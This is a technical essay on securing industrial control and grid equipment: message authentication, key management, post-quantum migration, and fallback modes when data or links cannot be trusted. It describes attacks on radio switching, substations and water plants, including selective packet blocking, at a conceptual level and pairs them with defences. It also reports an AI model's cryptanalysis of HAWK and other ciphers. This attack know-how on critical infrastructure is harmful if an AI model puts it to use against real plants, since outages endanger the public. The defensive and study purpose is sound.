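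They estimated that the system controls about 40 gigawatts (GW) of renewable generation and 20 GW of load. Switching the generation off and the load on at the same time would create a 60 GW shortfall. Continental Europe's grid holds enough fast reserve to survive the sudden loss of 3 GW, so in theory an attacker would need only 5% of the total to use up that reserve.

EFR disputed that such an attack could bring down the grid. The 60 GW figure is an upper limit because it adds up the most that the equipment can produce or consume. Solar farms produce nothing at night, and heating that is already on can't be switched on again. An attacker would also have to overpower strong transmitters over a large area, probably from several places at once. Nobody has tested this on the live grid, so the true figure is unknown. But the missing authentication is a weakness even if an attacker could reach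 only one town.

The receivers follow fixed instructions and contain no AI, but an AI system may depend on them. If a dispatch model schedules a cut in a solar farm's output and the grid company sends the order over this radio link, an intruder can send the opposite order. A forecasting model may then wrongly attribute the change in output to the weather.

### Which remedy fits where

| Remedy | Where it fits | What it leaves open |
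|---|---|---|
| Message authentication code | Fast or frequent messages within a small group of devices | Anyone who holds the shared key can forge messages |
| Digital signature | One sender with many receivers, and software updates | Slow on old processors |
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Commands to distant equipment over slow links | No secrecy |
| IEC 62351 | Substations and their links to control centres | Many older relays don't support it |
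| OPC UA | Factory machines and the software that supervises them | Owners can switch the security off |
| TLS | Connections between two devices over ordinary networks | Broadcast messages, and any path beyond the two ends |
| Gateway | Old devices that can't check anything themselves | The cable between the gateway and the device |

A message authentication code is the lightest of these. The sender computes a tag from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it by repeating the calculation with its own copy of the key. An intruder without the key has to guess the tag. A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an intruder who tries 100 a second needs up to 16 months. A tag this short may be acceptable on a slow radio link if repeated failures set off an alarm, but a 128-bit tag makes guessing impractical.

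If the long-wave receivers all shared one key, someone could take a receiver from a street lamp, extract the key and forge commands to all the others. A digital signature avoids this because the receivers hold only the public key. The radio link carries about 200 bits a second, so a 512-bit signature would add roughly 2.6 seconds to each message, which street lamps can tolerate. Post-quantum signatures are much longer and would be poorly suited to such a slow link.

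DNP3 Secure Authentication adds a challenge to the original protocol. When a control centre orders a pump to stop, the controller replies with a random number. The control centre calculates a tag from the order, the number and a shared key, and the controller acts only if the tag is correct. Replaying a recorded exchange fails because the old tag was calculated from a different number. On a link of 1,200 bits a second, 60 extra bytes take 0.4 seconds, so a faster mode puts the tag in the original command and uses a counter to show that the command is new. Operators can apply the check to critical commands only, but this leaves the readings sent back to the control centre, which an AI model may use, unprotected.

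The IEC 62351 family of standards covers most of the protocols a power company uses. It includes authentication for GOOSE, TLS for links to control centres, and roles that define what each user may do.

OPC UA was built with security from the start. It can sign and encrypt messages and give each user different rights, but it also has a mode with no security, which is convenient when an engineer first connects two machines. For *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, Dahlmanns and colleagues (2020) scanned the internet for OPC UA servers and found problems with the security settings on 92% of them. Servers open to the internet are probably less secure than average, but a buyer should still ask which security mode a machine uses rather than whether it supports OPC UA.

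With TLS, the protocol that protects web pages, a browser normally checks the website's certificate but the website doesn't check the browser's. In a plant, both machines need to check. TLS also protects only the connection. If a message service receives a command over one TLS link, stores it for an hour and forwards it over another, the command arrives an hour old even though both links worked correctly. The command therefore needs to include the time it was sent or the time it expires.

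For a Modbus controller from 2006, the practical choice is a gateway, a small computer that checks each message before passing it on in the old format. The gateway can also enforce permissions, such as letting a contractor read values but not write them, or rejecting any set point above 7.5 metres. Anyone who can reach the cable behind the gateway can still command the controller, so both belong in the same locked cabinet. The gateway also gives no protection against commands sent through an undocumented mobile modem on the controller.

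### Three milliseconds to trip a breaker

When a relay detects a short circuit, a breaker elsewhere in the substation may have to open almost immediately. The IEC 61850 standards, which define GOOSE, allow about 3 milliseconds for the most urgent messages to get from one device's software to another's, and authentication has to fit within that time.

Suppose the sending and receiving relays' software each need 1,000 microseconds to handle a message. The message is 200 bytes long and crosses three network switches and four cables at 100 megabits a second. Sending it takes 16 microseconds per cable, or 64 in total. At each switch it may have to wait for a 1,500-byte message to finish, which takes 120 microseconds, or 360 for all three. With these waits, the total is 2,424 microseconds, leaving 576 of the 3,000 allowed for authentication.

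Wei Dai, who wrote the cryptographic library Crypto++, measured the speed of cryptographic algorithms in 2009 on a 1.83 GHz Intel laptop processor. His published benchmarks give an idea of how much computing time authentication needs. The table applies them to the invented substation. Dai timed the signatures directly, and the figure for the authentication code is calculated from the speed he measured for SHA-256, its main component.

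| Method | Create the tag | Check the tag | Extra sending time | Total, with a limit of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,424 |
| Authentication code (HMAC with SHA-256) | 4 | 4 | 10 | 2,442 |
| RSA signature, 1,024-bit key | 1,480 | 70 | 41 | 4,015 |
| RSA signature, 2,048-bit key | 6,050 | 160 | 82 | 8,716 |
| Elliptic-curve signature, 256-bit | 2,880 | 8,530 | 20 | 13,854 |

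All times are in microseconds. The authentication code uses about 3% of the spare time, and it would still fit within that time on a relay ten times slower than the laptop. Every signature takes longer than the limit allows, including the one with the 1,024-bit key, which is too short to be secure today.

The first version of the IEC 62351 rules for GOOSE, from 2007, called for RSA signatures, and few manufacturers adopted them. The 2020 version uses authentication codes instead. Current server processors can create and check an elliptic-curve signature in well under a millisecond, so signing time may stop being a problem for new relays with fast enough chips, but it will remain a problem for relays already in service.

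The tag used in the faster method proves only that a message came from somewhere in a group, because a GOOSE message goes to several relays and they all need the same key to check it. If ten relays share a key and an intruder takes over one of them, the intruder can send valid trip orders in the name of any of the other nine. An operator can limit the damage by giving each group of relays its own key and keeping the groups as small as the protection scheme allows.

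### What a valid tag does not prove

The thermometer warmed in a hand would still sign its false temperature. An intruder who controls a device can make it sign any number. *CISA, Partners Release Fact Sheet on Securing Automatic Tank Gauge Systems* describes attackers who broke into gauges that monitor storage tanks, again through the internet, and manipulated their readings. If those gauges had signed their messages, the false readings would have arrived with valid signatures.

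Signing commands doesn't help either when the model that sends them relies on false data. If inflated solar readings lead the invented operator's dispatch model to empty the battery early, the command is still authentic, fresh and within the model's permissions.

Authentication still makes it harder to falsify readings. Without it, an intruder anywhere on the path can invent readings from all 20 solar farms. With a separate key for each farm, the intruder has to take over the farms' meters one by one or find a system that holds all the keys. If the intruder takes over only a few meters, the substation meter, which signs with its own key, can expose the false readings.

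A limit at the battery can slow the effect of commands that get through. If the battery's gateway allows power to change by no more than 10 MW a minute, a full swing of 100 MW takes ten minutes, which gives an engineer some time to notice. The limit would also slow the battery's response when a power station fails and the grid needs help within seconds, so the operator might exempt responses that the battery bases on its own measurement of the grid's frequency.

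### When the check itself fails

Plant operators raise the serious objection that a failed check can block a genuine command. If a key has just expired or was loaded incorrectly, or a clock is wrong, a breaker may reject the order to open during a short circuit. The short circuit may then burn equipment or injure someone, in which case the security system will have caused more harm than most intruders do. The designers of the train brake link faced a similar choice, since a failed check cannot block a brake command that needs no password.

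Whether a machine should obey a command that fails authentication depends on what the command does. Suppose that one in ten failed checks comes from an attack and the rest are genuine commands that failed because of a mistake. Opening a breaker unnecessarily costs €10,000, while failing to open it during a fault costs €1 million. Obeying an order to open the breaker despite the failed check then costs €1,000 on average (a tenth of €10,000), while refusing it costs €900,000 (nine tenths of €1 million). Refusing may be better when the order is to close a breaker, since closing it onto a line where people are working could kill them, while refusing only delays the return of power.

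But a relay that accepts every trip order with a bad tag gives no protection against forged ones, and an attacker who learns this will send many. The one-in-ten estimate would then be wrong. A better rule is for the relay to act on an order with a bad tag only if its own sensors also show an abnormal current. The relay would then ignore forged orders on a healthy line but usually still act on genuine ones during a fault. It must also be able to trip on its own measurements alone, as many relays already can, in case no order arrives.

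Most wrongful rejections come from mistakes that an operator can find in advance. A new system can run for several months checking every message and logging the failures without blocking anything. The log will show which devices have the wrong key or a drifting clock. A system left in this mode will log a forged command but still carry it out, so engineers should set a date for turning the blocking on, starting with commands that can safely wait, such as a new set point for the water tower.

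## Managing keys and replacing weakened cryptography

A controller needs a cryptographic key to detect and reject forged commands. Someone has to load that key, protect it and replace it for as long as the controller runs, and the controller may still be in service after the cryptographic method that uses the key is no longer secure.

### What a machine's identity rests on

Suppose the invented grid operator installs a new output meter at a solar farm. The meter generates a private key, stores it in a protected chip and sends the matching public key to a certificate authority, a service that vouches for machines. The authority confirms the meter's identity and issues a certificate, a signed statement, valid until a given date, that the public key belongs to the meter at farm 12. When the meter connects, the control centre checks the authority's signature and the date, then sends a random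 number for the meter to sign. A correct signature shows that the meter holds the private key.

The control centre can recognise 20 or 2,000 meters this way while storing only the authority's public key. But an intruder who takes over the authority can issue a certificate for a meter that doesn't exist.

The maker signs each version of a device's firmware, its built-in program. In a separate check, the device verifies this signature with a public key fixed in its hardware, known as a hardware root of trust. Every other protection depends on this check, because malicious firmware can accept any command and sign any reading.

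### How the keys fail

The easiest way to distribute keys to a large number of controllers is to give them all the same one. Siemens did this in 2013 with its S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers because it saw no practical way to distribute separate keys to industrial equipment. In 2022, researchers at the security company Claroty extracted the private key from a controller, which an attacker could have used against others in the same family. Siemens replaced the scheme with separate protection for each controller, but owners had to update each controller's configuration as well as its firmware.

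An expired certificate can stop a link without any attacker. If 400 devices have two-year certificates, the operator has to renew about 200 a year, and if 1% of the renewals go wrong, two links will fail each year. Certificates that last longer need fewer renewals, but a stolen key then stays useful for longer. The certificate authority's own certificate also expires, and every certificate that depends on it may stop working on the same day. If a device's battery goes flat, its clock may reset to 1 January 2000, and the device can then reject all current certificates because their start dates appear to be in the future. The operator should begin each renewal months early, so that there is time to send an engineer if the renewal fails.

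Someone who steals a manufacturer's signing key can produce malicious software that passes every signature check. Stuxnet's creators signed parts of it with keys apparently stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. Owners can revoke a stolen key by sending their machines an instruction to reject it, but a controller on an isolated network may never receive that instruction.

An intruder inside the manufacturer may not need the signing key. In 2015 the network-equipment company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in the firmware of its NetScreen firewalls. *On the Juniper backdoor*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes two flaws. One was a hard-coded remote-login password, and the other could let someone who monitored the firewalls' encrypted connections decrypt them. The code was in Juniper's own releases, so confirming that an update came from Juniper would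 not have helped.

Some devices also have a signature method that nobody can change. If that method weakens, an update can't safely fix it, because the device would use the weak method to check the update. An NSA advisory of December 2026 warns that buyers who overlook this may have to replace the hardware, according to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026).

### Which methods are exposed

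RSA, a widely used public-key method, relies on large numbers being hard to split into their prime factors. A toy public key might contain the number 3,233, and anyone who finds its factors, 53 and 61, can calculate the private key. A real 2,048-bit key contains a 617-digit number that no known method can factor on ordinary computers in a useful time. Elliptic-curve methods, such as ECDSA signatures, rely on a different mathematical problem and use shorter keys.

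A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody is known to have one, but Vought (2026) says in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a White House budget office memo, that one may appear in the coming decade and could then be used to impersonate devices. The vulnerable methods are used for signatures and for key exchange, in which two machines agree on a secret key over an open link. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out which NIST standards need replacing and what should replace them. The main replacements are ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures.

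Message authentication codes are much less exposed to quantum attack because there is no public key to work backwards from. An attacker has to search for the secret key, and the best general quantum search takes roughly the square root of the number of possible keys in steps. For a 128-bit key that is 2⁶⁴ steps, or about 585 years at a billion steps a second. A 256-bit key raises the number to 2¹²⁸, which is enough to remove the concern.

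In his memo, Vought nevertheless tells federal agencies to avoid protocols based on shared keys. The most likely reason is the work of managing the keys, since 400 machines that all need to communicate privately with one another would need 79,800 separate keys. In a plant where 400 devices communicate only with a control centre, 400 keys are enough, so there is less reason to follow the advice.

Plants also differ from offices in that they have to protect digital signatures before the secrecy of their traffic. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, which matters a great deal for diplomatic messages but very little for last year's pump readings, unless the recording contains a password still in use. A forged signature is useful only while some machine still trusts the key, but a controller installed in 2027 may trust the same firmware key until 2042.

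### What the June order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, on 22 June 2026. It directs the White House budget office to require federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It excludes national security systems, which have separate rules. It also calls for a proposed rule that would require certain government contractors to follow NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

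The order offers owners of critical infrastructure help with migration plans but sets them no deadline. Under Vought's memo, the remaining federal systems have until 2035. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition, which is stricter than the order's text. Otto also reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. This may help plant owners indirectly if manufacturers sell them the same products.

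### Findings that researchers have published

New mathematics can weaken a public-key method without a quantum computer. HAWK was a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that signatures took only 555 bytes in the smaller version meant for real use, and that many cryptographers saw HAWK as a successor to Falcon, another compact scheme.

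Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes an attack on the HAWK signature scheme that Claude Mythos Preview developed in about 60 hours. HAWK's security depends on hiding how two lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, relate to each other. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that made this relation easier to recover. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding a way to use the symmetry.

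The attack cut the work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target for attacks, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the demonstration code should take under four hours on a 96-core server. For HAWK-512, which was meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸, still far too many to carry out. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July anyway, because restoring its security by doubling the parameters would have made it uncompetitive. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no plant had to change anything.

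Anthropic also used the model to attack AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. The model sped up the best attack on a weakened version, with seven of the full cipher's ten rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800, but an attacker would still need about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. It was more successful against LEA, a cipher designed for low-power devices, recovering keys from a version with 13 of the full 24 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer. Full LEA remains unbroken, but buyers of small sensors have some reason to prefer AES, which researchers have studied more.

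On 30 November Anthropic published results on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The most prominent was a quantum attack whose running time grows unusually slowly as keys get longer, so longer keys add much less protection. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n, doubling n from 100 to 200 makes it about 10³⁰ times harder. If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, a rate called quasi-polynomial, the same change makes it only about 20,000 times harder.

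However, a panel of cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, at today's key sizes, the attack's enormous starting overhead makes it require far more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. The panel expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to continue migrating, use the highest security level each application can support, and be ready to replace individual methods. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. On 3 December NIST (2026) published a statement on the implications of recent research on cryptographic security.

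### The finding that governments have not described

On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about cryptography already in use. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some of it. The agencies did not publish the discoveries, but they assessed that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

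Many readers connected the statement with Anthropic's lattice results. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), ruled out a connection the next day (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid, but would not name the affected algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

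*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the engineer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected. These include P-256, which many devices use for ECDSA. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of national security systems to remove several common methods and suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which seems consistent with his inference. But the NSA doesn't describe the listed methods as broken, and none of them were approved for those systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agency could have written the same list without any new discovery.

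Other experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). This is weak reassurance because few people have seen the details of the finding. Whitehouse expects exploitation to remain a national security matter rather than a criminal one, but that should reassure grid operators less than bank customers, since states do attack grids. Until the details come out, an operator should treat any RSA or elliptic-curve key that it can't replace as a greater risk than it was in November, without assuming that anyone can already forge its signatures.

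### Signatures that don't fit in the message

An ECDSA signature on the P-256 curve takes 64 bytes. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the new standard signature, takes 2,420 bytes, which is more than the 1,500 an ordinary Ethernet packet can carry. The table shows the delay when each method is added to a 200-byte message on an old link that carries 1,200 bits a second.

| Method | Size of tag or signature | Whole message | Packets needed | Extra time on the slow link |
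|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message authentication code | 16–32 bytes | 216–232 bytes | 1 | 0.1–0.2 seconds |
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 bytes | 264 bytes | 1 | 0.4 seconds |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 2,620 bytes | 2 | 16 seconds |
| ML-DSA-87, the highest security level | 4,627 bytes | 4,827 bytes | 4 | 31 seconds |

The long-wave radio that switches street lamps and solar farms is slower still, and an ML-DSA-44 signature would occupy it for 97 seconds. GOOSE messages in substations can't use these signatures because the protocol has no way to split a message across packets. Lin (2026), in *High-level comments on additional signature schemes*, a discussion on NIST's forum, mentions a similar problem with card readers that accept at most 256 bytes at a time. HAWK's withdrawal matters to industrial buyers because its signature would have fitted in one Ethernet packet.

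Two machines that share a link can avoid most of the overhead by using the large signatures only when they connect. They prove their identities with ML-DSA, agree on a secret with ML-KEM, and then attach a short authentication code to each message. If a control centre polls an RTU every five seconds, signing all 17,280 daily replies with ML-DSA-44 would add 42 megabytes a day, more than three times what the 1,200-bit-per-second link can carry. Using 16-byte authentication codes instead would add 0.28 megabytes a day.

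### Migrate now, or fix the passwords first?

Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the call for post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible". Agencies in Britain and Australia also want faster adoption, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

The best reason for a plant to act quickly is that a controller bought next spring with a fixed ECDSA firmware key may keep that key for 15 years, whereas an owner can change a bad password in minutes. Someone who can forge a maker's signature can also prepare malicious firmware for every device that trusts it, while a stolen password usually opens only one device or site. HAWK's failure after two years of review suggests that warnings may also come too late for an operator that needs months to plan an outage.

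Nolen Johnson (2026), in *Tomorrow's quantum threat is today's open door*, argues that most OT owners have more urgent work. The people who attacked Europe's refrigerators got in through control interfaces open to the internet, without breaking any encryption. Johnson has assessed more than 35 utility sites and dozens of factories. Only a handful had mature defences, and most had default passwords, incomplete inventories and little or no segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest). Johnson believes fewer than 20% of utilities are ready for a realistic test attack.

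These sites come from one assessor's experience, not a random sample, but the incidents of 2026 support the argument. An attacker does not need to forge a signature when a controller obeys any well-formed Modbus command. Johnson also notes that most post-quantum guidance is written for office IT. CISA's first list of product categories supports this, since ExecutiveGov says it covers cloud services, web software, networking equipment and endpoint security.

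Johnson's point about hardware is less convincing. Many OT devices have under a gigabyte of memory, but programmers have run ML-DSA on microcontrollers with less than a megabyte. The harder problem is probably getting manufacturers to write, test and support updates for controllers they stopped selling years ago.

Johnson wrote eight days before the joint statement. The undisclosed finding strengthens the case for migration, but outsiders can't estimate by how much. Migration doesn't close an open control interface, however. The NCSC warned in November, in *Cyber chief*, that it expects AI to uncover and exploit longstanding weaknesses, which makes ordinary repairs more urgent too.

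The two sides mostly disagree about how to spend this year's budget, and the right choice depends on the plant. A waterworks with unsigned Modbus commands, a contractor's modem and no plans to buy controllers before 2032 should follow Johnson's advice almost completely. The hypothetical grid operator has already closed its exposed accounts, but it accepts battery firmware over the internet and will order new meters next year, so its weakest remaining point may well be a digital signature. Even the waterworks should put post-quantum requirements in its next purchase contract, because adding a clause takes little time away from changing passwords.

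### An order for the work

1. **Inventory.** For every key and certificate, record the device, the method, the expiry date, who can replace it and whether anyone can change the method. Include the keys that sign AI model updates and those that identify AI agents. The engineer who visits each cabinet can also note default passwords and unknown modems, so this step serves Johnson's programme as well. The NSA published a list of post-quantum questions for suppliers on 4 November. Under the June order, CISA should define by March 2027 what a cryptographic bill of materials, a list of the cryptography inside a product, must contain.

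2. **Firmware signing.** Size hardly matters here, because 2,420 bytes is 0.05% of a 5-megabyte firmware file. Makers can also use hash-based signatures such as LMS, which depend on neither lattices nor elliptic curves. Each key inside an LMS signing system may sign only once, so a maker that restores its signing server from an old backup could reuse one and make forgery possible. New devices should have a second trusted key in reserve and a protected way to change the method. For old devices that can't change, the operator should turn off remote updates where possible, check each file on a separate computer using a newer signature from the maker, and have an engineer install it on site.

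3. **Links between sites.** These usually run between computers that an operator can update. TLS 1.3 can combine an elliptic-curve key exchange with ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both to learn the session key. This protects the link's secrecy, but the machines still need post-quantum certificates to prove their identities. Once both ends support the new methods, engineers should disable the old ones, or an intruder may be able to trick the machines into choosing the weaker option. An operator with only a few fixed links can also load a 256-bit shared key at each end by hand.

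4. **Field devices behind gateways.** Most old controllers will never run ML-DSA, so a gateway has to handle the post-quantum connection to the control centre for them. The operator should choose a gateway with spare memory and replaceable methods, since it may have to change algorithms more than once before the controller behind it retires. Where a device only needs to report readings, a one-way link blocks network commands without relying on any key.

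## Running safely when data or communications cannot be trusted

Even if an operator manages its keys well, a controller will one day receive commands it cannot verify, or no commands at all, while its equipment is running. It then needs a fallback mode, which is a simpler way of running, automatic or manual, that does not depend on the suspect data, link or model. Engineers have to choose that mode in advance because the right choice depends on what the equipment would do if left alone.

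### When stopping is safe

A packaging line can stop at the loss of some production, but a glass furnace has to keep running because the glass would otherwise harden inside it. A chemical reactor that generates its own heat may need cooling water for hours after the feed stops, and sewage keeps arriving at a pumping station whatever its controller does.

Engineers often build the safe response into the hardware, where an intruder on the network can't change it. If a boiler loses power or its control signal, a spring closes the fuel valve. On a reactor's cooling-water pipe, a spring opens the valve instead.

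Many controllers keep their last setting when communication fails, which is safe only for a limited time. Suppose the water tower's controller loses the signal from its level sensor when the water is at 6 metres. If the valve was open and the level was rising by half a metre an hour, the tower will overflow at 8 metres after four hours. If the valve was closed and demand lowers the level by 1 metre an hour, the tower will be empty after six hours. The controller can therefore leave the valve alone for an hour or two while someone drives out with a gauge. If it loses contact with the control centre but still has the sensor, it can hold the level at 6 metres by itself for as long as necessary. Engineers call this local control, and it is probably the best fallback for most water and grid equipment.

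### 5,800 turbines without a link

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the management system of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the US company Viasat. They sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems by overwriting part of their memory. The German manufacturer Enercon, which relied on the service, lost remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of 11 GW.

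The turbines kept generating because each has its own controller, which adjusts the blades and shuts the turbine down in dangerous winds. If Enercon had programmed them to stop whenever the link failed, and they had been running at 30% of capacity, the grid would have lost 3.3 GW at once, more than the 3 GW its fast reserve can cover. However, a turbine that shut itself down after a fault while the link was down might have to wait for a technician to visit.

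### Poland, 29 December 2025

The attack on Poland came during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, describes the damage at 30 or more wind and solar farms. Intruders got into the substations connecting the farms to the grid and disabled the RTUs, in most cases by loading corrupted firmware that made them restart endlessly. The local grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the farms kept generating. The intruders had enough access to interrupt generation too, but according to CERT Polska, the national grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

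In two cases the intruders also disabled protection relays, which detect faults and disconnect the damaged equipment. A farm can safely keep running if it has lost only its communications link, but it may need to disconnect if its relays are disabled, because a failed cable might then stay live.

The intruders also attacked two plants that produce both heat and electricity. At the larger one, which supplies nearly half a million customers, security software blocked a program that would have wiped the plant's computers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers the smaller one, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. There the intruders stopped controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the process water treatment system shut down at about 7:00. Staff began repairs half an hour later, and customers lost neither heat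 nor electricity.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the smaller plant that day, and its managers first assumed a contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks. An operator should therefore treat an unexplained stop as a possible attack until someone finds the cause.

### Blocking a few messages

The Viasat and Polish attackers disabled equipment, which operators soon notice. In *ICS-Sniper*, Mitra, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a less obvious attack at the University of British Columbia. They built two versions of SWaT, the small research water-treatment plant, and moved its SCADA server to the cloud. The plant's six controllers coordinated through that server over an encrypted connection.

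The study assumes that the attacker controls an internet provider's router between the plant and the cloud. The attacker can see the size and timing of messages and block them, but can't read or change them. The attacker also knows nothing about the plant's control program. The attack requires a plant that runs in batches with idle periods between them, and controllers that send messages on a regular schedule. The pattern of messages changes when the plant moves to a new step. The attacker records full cycles to learn when this happens, then blocks messages around the same point in a later cycle.

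| Test | Messages blocked for | Share of the cycle's packets | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated controllers, start of cycle | 14 minutes | 4.7% | Clean-water pumping started about 15 minutes late |
| Simulated controllers, near the end | 14 minutes | 4.1% | A valve stayed open 9 minutes 11 seconds too long |
| Real controllers, start of cycle | 1 minute | 2.5% | Pumping started 2 minutes late |

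All three tests used simulated tanks, pumps and valves. UBC Science's *UBC researchers uncover new cyber threat to water and energy networks* (2026) reports that the team also tried its traffic analysis on power grid data, but demonstrated the disruption only for water treatment. The method may not work on plants that run continuously.

One controller stopped a pump, but the message reporting this to a second controller never arrived. The second controller kept using the last information it had, so a valve stayed open. Encryption and authentication worked as intended throughout but did not prevent this.

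The researchers also ran eight attack detectors. Network detectors react to arriving messages, so none raised an alarm until the blocking ended. In two of five tests, no detector raised an alarm during the attack. The researchers count an attack as detected only if a network detector and a detector that checks process readings both respond, because otherwise the operator can't tell where the problem is. By that standard, every attack succeeded. But in two tests with real controllers, a detector that checks process readings responded in under half a second. An operator who switched to local control on that alarm alone could have limited the damage without knowing the cause.

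Mitra and colleagues propose sending messages over several internet routes and varying their size and timing to disguise the traffic pattern. Disguising the pattern without disrupting the equipment's own timing is still an open problem. Sending a test message to check the link would not help, because the attacker blocks only messages of the size used for commands or data.

A time limit in each controller would be cheaper. The simulated controllers sent messages every 60 or 70 seconds, so the valve's controller could tolerate two missed messages and close the valve after three minutes without a message. The valve would then stay open for at most three minutes too long instead of more than nine. The operator would have to check that closing the valve early, after an ordinary network fault, does no harm.

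### A decision table for the invented operator

The hypothetical grid operator's battery has the same weakness as the valve because it keeps repeating its last command until it is full or empty. The operator can set a fallback for the battery and for every other input to its automated decisions. The figures below are examples, and real ones would come from the plant's own records.

| What is suspect | Sign | Fallback mode | Who may order the switch |
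|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements from the solar farms | They differ from the substation meter by over 15 MW for ten minutes | Forecast from weather data alone and hold 40 MW of extra reserve | The forecasting software, or the engineer on shift |
| Commands to the battery | Three in a row are missing, fail authentication or break a limit | Reduce power to zero over ten minutes, then respond only to the grid frequency that the battery measures itself | The battery's own controller, or the engineer on shift |
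| Satellite clock | It disagrees with the local clock by more than that clock's normal drift | Use the holdover clock and block automatic actions that depend on phase angles | The timing equipment, or the protection engineer |
| Dispatch model | It breaks a limit twice in an hour, or does worse than a fixed schedule for a day | Charge and discharge on a fixed daily schedule | A separate program, or the engineer on shift |
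| Several of these at once | Two signs within an hour | Disconnect remote links and run each site under local control | The engineer on shift, without asking a manager |

When the solar readings and the substation meter disagree, the operator doesn't know which is false, so the fallback forecast uses neither. The engineer on shift can start almost any fallback alone, because an unnecessary one usually only costs some money. Two people should approve the return to normal, because returning too early could let an intruder control the battery again.

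The last row needs testing before anyone relies on it. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, quotes security consultant John Strand, who says that owners can't isolate some old systems from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. A planned outage is a good time to unplug the remote links and see what stops working.

### Limits that the model cannot change

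CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns from AI to ordinary control, such as when the model's performance or safety falls too low, but they give no figures. For example, if the operator's AI forecast of solar output is usually wrong by 10 MW and a simple forecast by 25 MW, the operator could switch to the simple forecast when the AI's average error exceeds 25 MW for six hours, and switch back only after a full day below 15 MW. The gap between the two thresholds stops the system from switching back and forth. The operator should measure the error at the substation meter, because if an intruder inflated the solar farms' readings, the forecast would rise with them and look accurate.

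The agencies also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved. Nobody can usefully approve all 288 commands the dispatch model sends each day, but an engineer could approve the day's plan and any departure from it of more than 20 MW. Where a model changes the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state to determine when a person must step in.

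Other limits should hold whatever the model or the engineer decides. The battery stores 100 megawatt-hours when full, and its controller could block discharge below 30 megawatt-hours before the evening peak. A false forecast or a poisoned update might still waste some of the stored energy, but couldn't empty the battery before then. This works only if the model has no permission to change the limit.

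An independent safety system goes further by having its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the process. At the water tower, a float at 7.8 metres could close a second inlet valve through a plain wire. Many industrial plants use programmable safety controllers instead, but these are safe only while intruders can't reach them. In 2017 intruders reprogrammed such controllers over the network at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They could do this because someone had left a physical key switch in the programming position. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, but the intruders might have disabled the protection completely if they had made fewer mistakes.

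### Running a district alone

Islanding means separating part of a grid and running it on its own generation. If the hypothetical operator no longer trusts its connection to the wider grid, it could use a full battery to supply a nearby town that needs 30 MW for 3.3 hours. While the solar farms supply 20 MW, the battery provides only 10 MW and would last ten hours.

The battery must be able to set the island's frequency, but many batteries can only follow a larger grid's frequency. Reconnecting is also risky, because a spoofed clock can make the island and the grid appear synchronized when they aren't. An operator can check this manually without a clock, using an instrument that compares the two voltages directly at the breaker.

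### Running by hand

*Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that only 15% of respondents to SANS's 2026 survey said their sites could run by hand for more than 48 hours, while 40% didn't know. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the OT Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, repeats the 15% figure, describing it as the share that could fully sustain manual operation for that long.

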